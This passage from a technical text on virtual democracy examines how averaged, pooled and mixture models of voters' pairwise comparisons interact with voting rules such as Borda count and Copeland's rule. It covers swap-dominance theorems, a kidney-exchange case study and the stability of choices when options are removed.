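The averaged model follows the majority closely in the simulation, but it agreed with Borda count on only 93.9% of decisions. Some mismatches must come from sampling, but Borda count can also depart from the majority when there are more than two options, because it adds up each option's support against all the others. For example, suppose the voters' mean weight is 1 on the first of two features and 0 on the second, about which they are evenly divided. Option a has features (1.1, 4), b has (1, 0) and c has (0, 0).

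| Option | Support against a | Support against b | Support against c | Borda score per voter | Utility in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51% | 60% | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| b | 49% | – | 76% | 1.25 | 1 |
| c | 40% | 24% | – | 0.64 | 0 |

The averaged model picks a, which a majority prefers to each of the other two options, while Borda count picks b. Option a has a large amount of the feature that divides the voters, so many of them rank it last, and b has none of it. Averaging hides this division because the positive and negative weights cancel out. Whether that is an error depends on whether one wants the majority's choice or a choice that fewer people strongly oppose. The mismatches in the simulation are therefore not all failures to follow the majority.

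### Minorities and strategic answers

Averaging also affects how often a minority gets the option it prefers. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with one weight vector shared by all its members. They gave every vector length 1, so that neither group gains from having larger fitted weights, and drew options from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Under these assumptions, the fraction of pairs of options that two vectors rank differently equals the angle between the vectors divided by 180°. Vectors at right angles, for example, rank half of all pairs differently.

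The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, closer to the majority's. When the groups rank a pair differently, the minority wins if the averaged vector ranks the pair as the minority does. The share of these pairs that the minority wins depends on the angles between the vectors. For a minority of 30%, the geometry gives these results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Contested pairs won by the minority |
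|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

When the majority and minority nearly agree, the minority wins almost in proportion to its size. It wins less often as the two groups disagree more, so it has the least influence when they disagree most. Feffer and colleagues regard this as a fairness problem even when everyone answers honestly.

Proportionality is a demanding standard, though, and the mean profile can do worse by it. If all voters have strong preferences, a 30% minority loses every contested choice between two options, because each one becomes a majority vote. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about pooled models. When slightly more than half of the population prefers one of two options, a method that always picks the highest-scoring option gives the larger group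 everything. Averaging favors the minority more than a majority vote does in this setting.

Feffer and colleagues then let the groups misreport their preferences. The majority can always make the averaged vector point in its true direction, whatever the minority reports. Suppose the 30% minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector. The majority can tilt its report 25.4° to the opposite side, so that its sideways component, weighted by its 70% share (0.7 × sin 25.4° ≈ 0.3), cancels the minority's. Such a pair of reports can be an equilibrium, in which neither group gains by changing its report. In every equilibrium, the majority wins all contested cases.

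An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and 125° for one of 45%. If the groups are more strongly opposed than that, at least one of them always has a reason to change its report. (The result covers only pure strategies, in which a group doesn't randomise between reports.)

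The model assumes that people report weight vectors directly and know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. A visitor to the Moral Machine website only compares pairs and can't see how others have answered. Strategic answering is more plausible among a few dozen stakeholders of a charity, who may know each other's views and have a direct interest in the outcome. Fixing the length of every vector does prevent one manipulation that is possible in the original procedure, where a small group of voters could shift the average disproportionately by answering with perfect consistency.

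The alternatives that Feffer and colleagues discuss have drawbacks too. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the voters' weights for each feature separately. It gives the groups no reason to misreport in their setting, but the majority always wins. Randomised dictatorship uses the model of one person picked at random. It is proportional on average and rewards honesty, but the decision depends on chance and on only one person's preferences. Feffer and colleagues also note that switching from averaging to Borda count doesn't necessarily remove strategic voting.

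### Pooling everybody's answers

The designers can fit a pooled model without any individual models by finding the single β that maximises the likelihood of all comparisons, as if one person had made them all. With millions of answers, the shortage of data that affects the individual models mostly disappears. But the pooled model treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60% of people would always choose a over b and 40% would always choose b, the model represents them as one person who picks a 60% of the time. People who answer more questions also get more weight, unless the designers correct for it.

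Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used a pooled Bradley–Terry model to set priorities in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These traits give eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. They recruited 289 people online, and each judged all 28 pairs, for 8,092 comparisons in all.

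| Patient | Comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

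Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and then, among the solutions that reach this number, picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but when the scores were used, the highest-scoring type of patient found one nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match.

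Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the scores may not reflect how important it is to save each patient. They therefore repeated the simulation with scores that kept the order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the matches hardly changed. The size of the scores can still change the choice in some cases. With the original scores, saving one patient of the first type and one of the last has a higher total than saving two of the second type (1.003 against 0.472), but with the evenly spaced scores it has a lower one (1.993 against 1.998). Such cases apparently made little difference in the simulations. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), replaces the single pooled model with one that allows for differences between people.

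### When a pooled fit reproduces Borda count

In the kidney data, the scores follow the same order as the shares of comparisons won. This is no coincidence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that under certain conditions a pooled Bradley–Terry model orders the options by their Borda scores. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope with respect to each option's utility must be zero. For the Bradley–Terry model this means that

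sum over z of P(y beats z) = sum over z of σ(r_y − r_z),

where r is the fitted utility, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic curve and z runs over the other options. The left side is y's Borda score in the data. The right side is the score that the model predicts, and it rises with r_y. Adding the constant σ(0) = 1/2 for z = y turns the right side into the same increasing function of r_y for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted utility.

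The proof requires that every option has its own freely adjustable utility, that the data contain the population's true preference share for every pair, and that every option faces the same mix of opponents. The kidney study met the requirements on utilities and opponents, since each type of patient had its own score and each person judged every pair. Its shares came from a sample of 289 people, so the scores follow the Borda order of that sample. With TM noise the result is not exact, because the slope of the log-likelihood weights pairs differently depending on how lopsided the model's predicted shares are.

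Under these conditions, the pooled model and the mean profile lead to the same Borda winner, because Borda count depends only on the share of voters on each side of each pair. But pooling loses information that other rules use. If half of the voters rank three options a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every pair is tied. The same is true if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Plurality would treat these electorates differently, because a and c share the first places in the first, and b and c share them in the second. No method can distinguish the two electorates using only the pooled comparisons.

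### Conditions that pooled models meet and violate

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia examined which conditions from voting theory a pooled model satisfies when every option has its own utility. They proved that a large class of random-utility models, including Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry, satisfies two of these conditions.

The model satisfies **Pareto efficiency**, which roughly means that an option everybody prefers to another should rank at least as high. Formally, a must not rank below b if a beats b more often than it loses to b and, against every other option, a has more wins and fewer losses than b. This holds because if the fitted model ranked b above a, swapping their utilities would increase the likelihood, so the model couldn't have been the best fit.

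The model also satisfies **monotonicity**. Adding a comparison in which *a* beats *b* never lowers *a*'s utility relative to any other option and never raises *b*'s. Monotonicity is much harder to prove, because adding a comparison between two options shifts the utilities of all the options.

Pooled estimation violates **pairwise majority consistency**, which requires the model to return the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one. Suppose three of five voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, so the majority ranking is a, b, c. If each voter judges every pair once, the Bradley–Terry strengths are about 1 for a, 1.36 for b and 0.29 for c. The model ranks b first and predicts that 58% of voters prefer b to a, but only 40% do. All five voters prefer b to c, and the model can only reflect this by giving b a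 high utility, which also raises b's predicted support against a. Borda count on the mean profile also picks b here, with 7 points to a's 6, so a designer who accepts Borda count already accepts this kind of departure from the majority.

**Separability** fails too. It requires that if two datasets each lead the model to rank a above b, the combined dataset must too. Suppose voters in two cities compare a and b only with a third option, c.

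| | a's wins against c | b's wins against c |
|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| City 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Both | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

A model fitted to the data from either city ranks a above b, but a model fitted to the combined data ranks b above a. The cities' data contain different numbers of questions about each option, so most of a's comparisons come from the city that likes c and most of b's come from the other city. This is Simpson's paradox, and designers can prevent it in this example by asking about each pair equally often. With one model per voter, the imbalance makes the estimates less precise, but each city has the same weight in the comparison of a with c as in the comparison of b with c.

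These results assume that each option has its own utility. Virtual democracy instead computes utilities from features, and with this restriction the pooled model loses Pareto efficiency too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied linear utilities in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* because developers often train language models with a reward function learned from people's pooled comparisons. They proved that fitting a linear model can violate both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, even if every pair appears equally often. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of other methods that minimise a convex loss.

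*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a numerical version of their construction. In it, 60% of voters have the weights (1, 1) and 40% have (−1, 0). The six options form three pairs of near-copies.

| Option | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 |
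| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If all voters rank the options by these utilities and the designers fit a linear Bradley–Terry model to the pooled results, the best weights are about (0.26, 0.02). The fitted utility of c′ is about −0.002, below c's utility of 0, so the model ranks c above c′ even though every voter prefers c′. Since a and b differ only in the first feature and 60% of voters prefer a, the fit gives that feature a positive weight. This weight also accounts fairly well for the other pairs, so weighting the second feature improves the fit very little. Misranking c and c′ barely lowers the likelihood because their features are so similar.

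This mistake cannot occur with the other two routes if the voters' weights are known. The averaged model has weights 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) = (0.2, 0.6), which put c′ ahead of c by 0.01. In general, if β_i·D is positive for every voter, the dot product of D with the mean of the β_i is also positive. In the mean profile, each voter is more likely to rank c′ than c above any given third option, and more likely than not to rank c′ above c, so c′ has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues propose a different remedy for linear models, a variant of Copeland's rule limited to rankings consistent with every unanimous preference.

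Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia suggest that their positive results may justify fitting one pooled model instead of one per voter, which could make the estimates more accurate. That argument works for a fixed list of alternatives, such as the eight types of kidney patient, but is much weaker for cars or food donations, where utilities have to be computed from features. If voters have answered too few questions to fit separate models, hierarchical estimation can help without giving everyone the same model.

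### Mixtures of a few models

Designers could also use a mixture of K models, somewhere between one model and a million, each with its own weight vector β_k and a share w_k of the electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest this to make the summary more accurate than a single averaged model. In the example with three voters, two models are enough to give alternative a the same 47.4% support as the full mean profile. One has a gap of −0.8 and a share of 2/3, and the other has a gap of 3 and a share of 1/3.

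Noothigattu and colleagues leave open how to construct such a mixture and how to aggregate it. The result that most voting rules agree on a single TM model, which the next section explains, doesn't apply to a mixture, so the designers would have to choose a voting rule again. Some rules may take a lot of computation, but Borda count is easy to compute. The support for a over b is the sum of w_k Φ(β_k·D) over the K models, so with ten models and ten options the designers need only 450 values of Φ.

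Building the mixture is harder. One method is to sort the fitted vectors β_i into K clusters and average each cluster, but this repeats the problem of averaging on a smaller scale, and a small group with distinctive views may end up inside a larger cluster. Another is to fit the K models directly to the comparisons, but the likelihood can have several peaks, so the program may stop at one that isn't the highest. This method also requires a record of which answers came from the same person.

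On the Moral Machine data, a perfect mixture could raise agreement with Borda count on the mean profile by at most 1.8 percentage points with two options and 4.9 with ten. The gain could be larger in an electorate with a few sharply opposed groups, where a single averaged vector may not describe any voter.

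## Swap-dominance: why most voting rules agree on a single model

After merging the voters' models into a single TM model, the designers still have to choose a voting rule for the profile it generates and compute the result quickly.

The choice of rule can matter even with three options. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) gives an example with the equivalent of 11 voters.

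| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

Option a beats both b and c by 6 votes to 5, so it wins under Copeland's rule. But b wins under plurality, with 5 first places against 4 for a and 2 for c, and under Borda count, with 14 points against 12 for a and 7 for c.

Voting rules can be slow to compute because m options have m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 possible rankings. Ten options have 3,628,800, and the TM model has no explicit formula for the probability of any of them. For ten options, Borda count and Copeland's rule need only the 45 pairwise probabilities. Plurality needs the probability that each option comes first among all ten, and Kemeny's rule chooses among all 3.6 million rankings to find the one that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences.

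Noothigattu and colleagues solved both problems with one theorem. If the profile comes from a single TM or PL model, an option with the highest μ is among the winners under every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. The designers can therefore find a winner just by comparing the options' utilities. The proof uses a relation between options called swap-dominance.

### What swap-dominance requires

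Option a **swap-dominates** option b in a profile if every ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with only a and b exchanged.

The earlier PL example, with strengths 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, shows how to check this. It has six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability | In sixtieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| a, c, b | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
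| b, a, c | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| b, c, a | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| c, a, b | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| c, b, a | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

Each pair of options has three swaps to check, one for each position of the third option. The next table gives the probabilities in sixtieths.

| Pair | Third option last | Third option in the middle | Third option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | abc 20, bac 15 | acb 10, bca 5 | cab 6, cba 4 |
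| a and c | acb 10, cab 6 | abc 20, cba 4 | bac 15, bca 5 |
| b and c | bca 5, cba 4 | bac 15, cab 6 | abc 20, acb 10 |

The first number is larger in all nine cells, so a swap-dominates b and c, and b swap-dominates c.

Swap-dominance is a demanding condition. With m options, each pair requires m!/2 comparisons, which is 60 for five options and about 1.8 million for ten, and a single failure breaks the relation. Swap-dominance implies two weaker conditions that Fioravanti and colleagues study separately. The first is a pairwise majority. The three comparisons of a with b add up to 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 sixtieths for a and 15 + 5 + 4 = 24 for b, so a has 60% support. The second is position dominance, which means that for every k, at least as many voters rank a among their top k options as rank b there. It follows because swapping a and b in a ranking with only b in the top k gives a ranking with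 only a there, and the new ranking is at least as probable.

In the profile with 11 voters, the two weaker conditions favour different options. A majority of voters prefer a to b, but b has more first places and appears in more voters' top two (9 against 8). Neither option swap-dominates the other. The ranking a, b, c has 4 voters and b, a, c has only 2, which favours a, but b, c, a has 3 voters and a, c, b has none, which favours b.

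Statisticians knew the idea before it entered the literature on virtual democracy. In *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, a 2017 revision of lecture notes from around 1993, Marden uses the term "complete consensus" for a strict version that covers every pair of options. It requires that, for any two options, the same one is always more likely to take the better of the two remaining positions, wherever the other options are ranked. This rules out interactions between options, as in one of Marden's examples, where people prefer 7-Up to Sprite when Coke comes first, but Sprite to 7-Up when Coke comes second. In that case neither 7-Up nor Sprite would swap-dominate the other, however large the overall majority for one of them.

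### Voting rules that respect it

A voting rule is **swap-dominance efficient** if, whenever a swap-dominates b, b wins only if a also wins. Noothigattu and colleagues prove by contradiction in their Lemma 4.4 that every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule has this property. The PL example is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose such a rule picked b but not a as a winner in that example.

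1. Match each ranking that has a above b with its swapped partner and set aside the surplus. The surplus is 5 sixtieths of abc, 5 of acb and 2 of cab.
2. On these surplus ballots, move b up until it is directly below a. This turns acb into abc and leaves the other ballots as they are. Since b was winning and a was losing, monotonicity implies that b still wins and a still loses.
3. On the same ballots, move a down to the place that b had at the start. The surplus ballots now read bac, bca and cba. Option a must still lose, because if it won here, moving it back up would keep it among the winners, which contradicts the previous step.
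4. Compare the result with the original profile. The ranking abc now has 15 sixtieths and bac has 20, acb has 5 and bca has 10, and cab has 4 and cba has 6. This is the original profile with the names a and b exchanged. Since b won in the original, neutrality requires a to win here, but the previous step showed that a loses.

The contradiction means that no such rule exists. The same steps work for any number of options and any profile in which a swap-dominates b. They require swap-dominance because it guarantees that no surplus is negative. If some ranking with b above a had more weight than its partner, the exchange would have to move a up on those ballots, and monotonicity would not rule out a becoming a winner.

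The lemma covers plurality, Borda count, every other positional scoring rule and Copeland's rule. It also covers maximin, which scores each option by its worst head-to-head result, and Bucklin's rule, which finds the smallest k such that more than half of voters rank an option among their top k.

Monotonicity is sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, violates monotonicity. Yet if a swap-dominates b, it still does after other options are eliminated, so a never has fewer first places than b. The rule can eliminate a before b only by breaking a tie against a.

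Fioravanti and colleagues extend the agreement to several rules that use pairwise majorities, including those of Kemeny, Dodgson, Young and Nanson. When majorities form a cycle, these rules may choose b and reject a although most voters prefer a to b. But if a consistent permutation process never produces majority cycles, all these rules choose exactly the options that no other option beats head-to-head. A single TM or PL model is such a process, so these rules also choose the options with the highest μ.

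Efficiency alone is a weak condition. A rule that declares every option a winner, whatever the ballots, is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, so it is efficient. Borda count and Copeland's rule satisfy a stricter condition, used in the next section, that excludes unwanted extra winners.

### Why a higher utility leads to swap-dominance

The other half of the proof concerns the models. Noothigattu and colleagues show that in a TM or PL model, a swap-dominates b whenever μ_a is at least as large as μ_b. (They call μ the mode utility, because it marks the peak of the utility's distribution in both models.)

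Take two values u₁ > u₂. Either a draws u₁ and b draws u₂, or a draws u₂ and b draws u₁. In the TM model, the density of option a's utility at u is proportional to exp(−(u − μ_a)²), and the two utilities are independent, so the density of each outcome is a product of two such terms. When one product is divided by the other, the squares cancel out, and the outcome in which a draws the higher value is more likely by a factor of

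exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(μ_a − μ_b)).

If μ_a > μ_b, both differences in the exponent are positive, so the factor is greater than 1. For example, with μ_a = 1, μ_b = 0.5, u₁ = 1.2 and u₂ = 0.2, the exponent is 1, and a is about 2.7 times as likely to draw the higher value as the lower one. If μ_a = μ_b, the factor is exactly 1.

The same comparison in the PL model gives a factor of

exp((e^(−u₂/γ) − e^(−u₁/γ))(s_a − s_b)),

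where s is an option's strength and γ the scale of the Gumbel noise. The first bracket is positive because u₂ is the smaller value, and the second is positive if a is the stronger option. With strengths 3 and 2, scale 1 and the values 1 and 0, the factor is about 1.9.

These factors compare utilities, and swap-dominance follows by extending the comparison to rankings. The probability of the ranking c, a, b is the total probability of all the draws of utilities that produce it. Swapping the utilities of a and b in any of these draws gives a draw that produces the ranking c, b, a and is no more likely. Adding up over all the draws, we find that c, a, b is at least as probable as c, b, a. The same argument works with any number of other options, because their utilities are independent of those of a and b and have the same density in both draws.

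For the PL model, the result also follows from the formula for a ranking's probability, which is the product of all the strengths divided by the product of the total strength remaining before each draw. In the example, the product of the strengths is always 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. For a, b, c the remaining totals are 6, 3 and 1, which gives 6/18 = 1/3. For b, a, c they are 6, 4 and 1, which gives 6/24 = 1/4. Removing the stronger option earlier leaves smaller totals for the later draws, which makes the ranking more probable.

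Marden reports the same result for complete consensus and cites work by Henery (1981) and by Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci (1991). *Functions Decreasing in Transposition and Their Applications in Ranking Problems* (1977) treats such swap inequalities even more generally. It covers functions of two lists of numbers whose value does not fall when swapping two entries of one list makes them match the order of the other, and it examines how this property carries over under integration. Noothigattu and colleagues added the link with voting rules and with options that come from an infinite range.

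### The two theorems

Theorem 4.7 of Noothigattu and colleagues combines the two halves. It applies to any permutation process in which swap-dominance ranks all possible options in a single order, with ties allowed. This means that for any two options, at least one must swap-dominate the other in every finite list containing both. Swap-dominance must also be transitive, so if a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c.

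Swap-dominance is not always transitive. Fioravanti and colleagues give a profile of three voters with the rankings a, c, b; a, b, c; and c, b, a. Here a swap-dominates c and c swap-dominates b, but a does not swap-dominate b, because one voter has the ranking c, b, a and none has c, a, b. This cannot happen in TM and PL models, where the order of dominance is the order of the μ values.

If swap-dominance gives a single order, every finite list of options has a top option a that swap-dominates all the others. The theorem states that a is among the winners under every swap-dominance efficient rule. If a did not win, efficiency would rule out all the others, since a dominates them. The rule would then return no winner, which contradicts the definition of a voting rule.

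Theorem 4.1 is the special case that virtual democracy uses. For a TM or PL model and any finite list of options, an option with the highest μ is among the winners under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule.

In the PL example, the option with the highest μ is a. The table shows how it does under five rules.

| Option | First places (plurality) | Borda score | Head-to-head wins (Copeland) | Worst head-to-head share (maximin) | Smallest k with a majority (Bucklin) |
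|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| b | 33% | 1.07 | 1 | 40% | 2 |
| c | 17% | 0.58 | 0 | 25% | 3 |

Under Bucklin's rule, a only ties with b for the win. Exactly half of the voters rank a first, which is not a majority, so a needs second places as well, just as b does. Some versions of the rule would break this tie by comparing how many voters rank each option in their top two, and a would then win by 85% to 73%. The theorem allows for such ties.

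The surplus ballots in the table account for a's lead over b in Borda points. Exchanging a and b moves each by one place in abc and cab, and by two places in acb. The surpluses for these rankings are 5, 2 and 5 sixtieths, respectively, so a leads b by (1 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 5)/60 = 0.28 points, the difference between their Borda scores of 1.35 and 1.07.

For a car with failed brakes, the theorem reduces the fourth step of the procedure to a short calculation. The car multiplies each option's 23 features by the averaged weights, adds the products and picks the option with the highest total. Ten options take 230 multiplications, and the car never has to compute the probability of a ranking.

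### Where the disagreement between voters went

The rules agree because a single TM or PL model has only one underlying ordering of the options, the one given by μ. The rankings it generates vary only by random departures from that ordering. The model treats a population as many copies of one somewhat inconsistent person, so there is no systematic disagreement among voters that different rules could resolve differently.

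Real electorates can disagree in a more organised way than TM or PL models allow. Marden gives an example in which 55% of people rank the options A, B, C and 45% rank them in reverse. A is more likely than B to come first, but also more likely to come last. No TM or PL model can produce this profile, because one of the two options would have to swap-dominate the other, which rules out that combination. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule all pick A, but the rule that picks the option with the fewest last places chooses B, which nobody ranks last. If designers replace this electorate with a single TM or PL model, the rules will agree again, but only because the model omits the pattern that made them disagree.

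Merging the voters before the vote can also change the winner under Borda count. In the previous section's example, where the electorate is divided over one feature, Borda count picks b from the mean profile. From the averaged model of the same voters, it picks a, with 1.40 points against 1.30 for b.

The option with the highest mean utility also has the highest sum, so the car makes the same choice it would make by adding up the voters' fitted utilities, a method that virtual democracy was meant to avoid. A voting rule applied afterwards uses only the averaged utilities, so it cannot correct the influence of a voter with unusually large weights.

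Fioravanti and colleagues view the agreement more favourably. They argue that it helps a designer justify a decision, because the designer can appeal to the attractive properties of all the rules that would have made the same choice. They also note that it avoids many of the negative results in voting theory. For example, majorities can form a cycle in an unrestricted electorate, but under a single TM or PL model they always follow the order of μ.

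These justifications are valid for the profile that the model generates, but whether they apply to the voters depends on how well the model represents them. In the earlier three-voter example, a designer could correctly report that a beats b head-to-head in the averaged model, but not that most voters prefer a, since two of the three prefer b. If the voters' majorities form a cycle, averaging the voters' weights removes it before any voting rule is applied. Because all five rules depend on the same averaged model, their agreement is not five separate pieces of evidence that the choice is right.

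The theorem also gives no reason to prefer Borda count to other rules. Plurality, Copeland's rule and even the rule that counts last places satisfy the same conditions, so a designer with a single TM or PL model could use any of them. An argument for Borda count needs a setting where the rules can give different answers, such as the food donations of Kahng and colleagues, where the voters' models stay separate. Their argument for Borda count is based on how it performs when the predicted votes contain errors.

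## Stability: does the choice survive when options are removed

The agreement among voting rules holds for one list of options at a time. Noothigattu and colleagues also examine stability, meaning whether the option chosen from a list is still chosen after other options are removed.

Let A be a list of options and B a shorter list taken from it. A permutation process Π and a voting rule f are a **stable** pair if, whenever B still contains a winner from A, the winners from B are exactly the winners from A that remain. In symbols,

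f(Π(A)) ∩ B = f(Π(B)) whenever f(Π(A)) ∩ B is not empty.

This equation combines two requirements. Contraction means that a winner stays a winner when other options are removed. A diner violates contraction by choosing apple pie over brownies, but brownies when chocolate mousse is also on the menu. Expansion means that if B still contains a winner from A, every winner from B must also be a winner from A, so removing options can't turn a loser into a winner while an original winner remains.

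Noothigattu and colleagues relate stability to conditions that the economist Amartya Sen studied in 1971. Sen's contraction condition is the one above, but his expansion condition is weaker. It only requires that an option chosen from each of two lists also be chosen from the combined list. Brandt and Dong (2022) explain in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* that Sen's two conditions together mean the choices follow some pairwise preference without cycles. With the stronger expansion condition, the choices follow a complete ranking with ties allowed, so a stable electorate chooses like one person with a fixed ranking.

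A voting rule that follows the majority when only two options are left cannot always keep the same winner after a losing option is removed. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Whichever option wins among the three, a majority prefers one of the other two to it, so it loses to that option when the third is removed.

Other voting rules have the same problem. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, state Arrow's impossibility theorem in terms of the weak axiom of revealed preference, which has the same form as stability. With three or more options, no rule can satisfy this axiom for every electorate and also meet three modest conditions: it never chooses the worse of two options when all voters agree which is worse, its choice depends only on preferences among the listed options,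 and no single voter always gets their way. Designers who want stability therefore have to restrict the profiles that can occur, as a single TM or PL model does.

### How Borda count fails

Noothigattu and colleagues show the failure with a profile in which half of the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. The table gives the average Borda points per voter.

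| Option | Among all five | Among w, x and y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 |
| y | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| u | 2 | – |
| w | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| v | 1 | – |

Option x wins when all five options are available. If the losing options u and v are removed, y wins, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Half the voters rank x three places above y, with u and v in between. The other half rank y two places above x, with w in between. Removing u and v cuts x's lead in the first half to one place and leaves y's lead in the other half unchanged.

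Copeland's rule gives the same two results. Among all five options, x beats u and v and ties with w and y, so it wins with 2 points. Among w, x and y, y beats w and the other two pairs tie, so y wins.

Every positional scoring rule has this problem. Brandt and Harrenstein prove that no such rule always keeps the same set of winners when only losers are removed, a weaker requirement than stability. Suppose three voters rank a, c, b, two rank b, a, c and one ranks c, b, a. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, a has 3 + 2s points, b has 2 + s and c has 1 + 3s. Option a wins for any s between 0 and 1. Without c, a and b tie with three votes each, so both win.

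### A stricter condition on the voting rule

Swap-dominance efficiency, the condition behind the agreement among rules, lets a dominated option win as long as the option that dominates it wins too. Such extra winners can disappear when the list shrinks, which violates contraction. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. A rule is **strongly swap-dominance efficient** if, whenever a swap-dominates b, it satisfies the following:

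- If b does not also swap-dominate a, then b loses.
- If b does also swap-dominate a, then both win or both lose.

To see why Borda count qualifies, match each ranking σ that has a above b with the ranking σ′ that exchanges the two. Let σ(a) be the position of a in σ, and π(σ) the probability of σ. In σ, a gets σ(b) − σ(a) more points than b, and in σ′, b gets the same number more than a. Together, the two rankings add

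(σ(b) − σ(a)) × (π(σ) − π(σ′))

to a's lead. The first factor is at least 1, and swap-dominance ensures that the second is never negative. If b does not swap-dominate a, at least one pair of rankings makes a positive contribution, so a has strictly more points and b cannot win. If each option swap-dominates the other, every contribution is zero and they tie.

The same argument works for any positional scoring rule that gives fewer points to each lower position, with the gap in points replacing the gap in positions. Under Copeland's rule, if a swap-dominates b, then a has at least as much support as b against any third option, so a beats every third option that b beats. If b does not also swap-dominate a, then a beats b head-to-head, so a has at least one more victory than b.

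Plurality doesn't satisfy the stricter condition, because it ignores every pair of rankings in which neither a nor b comes first. The following profile, also from Noothigattu and colleagues, shows how this can matter.

| Ranking | Share | Ranking with a and b exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35% | b, a, c | 35% |
| a, c, b | 10% | b, c, a | 10% |
| c, a, b | 10% | c, b, a | 0% |

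Option a swap-dominates b, and both swap-dominate c. Options a and b differ only in the last row, where c comes first, so they tie under plurality with 45% each. When c is removed, its voters' preference for a over b counts, and a wins alone with 55%. Plurality is therefore not stable here, since b is a winner on the longer list but loses on the shorter one. Borda count picks a alone from both lists. On the longer list, a scores 1.35 points and b scores 1.25.

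### From one order of dominance to stable choices

Noothigattu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.20 that a strongly swap-dominance efficient rule is stable with any consistent permutation process in which swap-dominance ranks all options in a single order, with ties allowed. Theorem 4.12 is the special case for virtual democracy, in which Borda count and Copeland's rule are stable with a TM or PL model.

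The proof first shows, in Lemma 4.18, that removing options neither destroys nor creates dominance. By consistency, the probability of a ranking of the shorter list is the sum of the probabilities of all the longer rankings that reduce to it when the options are removed. If a swap-dominates b on the longer list, each term in this sum is at least as large as the corresponding term with a and b exchanged. The same is then true of the sums, so a also swap-dominates b on the shorter list.

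Without a single order, removing options can create dominance. Among the 11 voters in the previous section's example, a doesn't swap-dominate b at first, but removing c leaves only the 6 to 5 majority for a, so a then swap-dominates b. To see why this can't happen with a single order, suppose that a swap-dominates b on the shorter list but not on the longer one.

1. In a single order, one of the two options must dominate the other on every list, so b dominates a on both lists.
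2. On the shorter list, each option now dominates the other, so exchanging them never changes a ranking's probability.
3. On the longer list, b dominates a but a does not dominate b, so at least one ranking with b above a is strictly more probable than its partner, and none is less probable.
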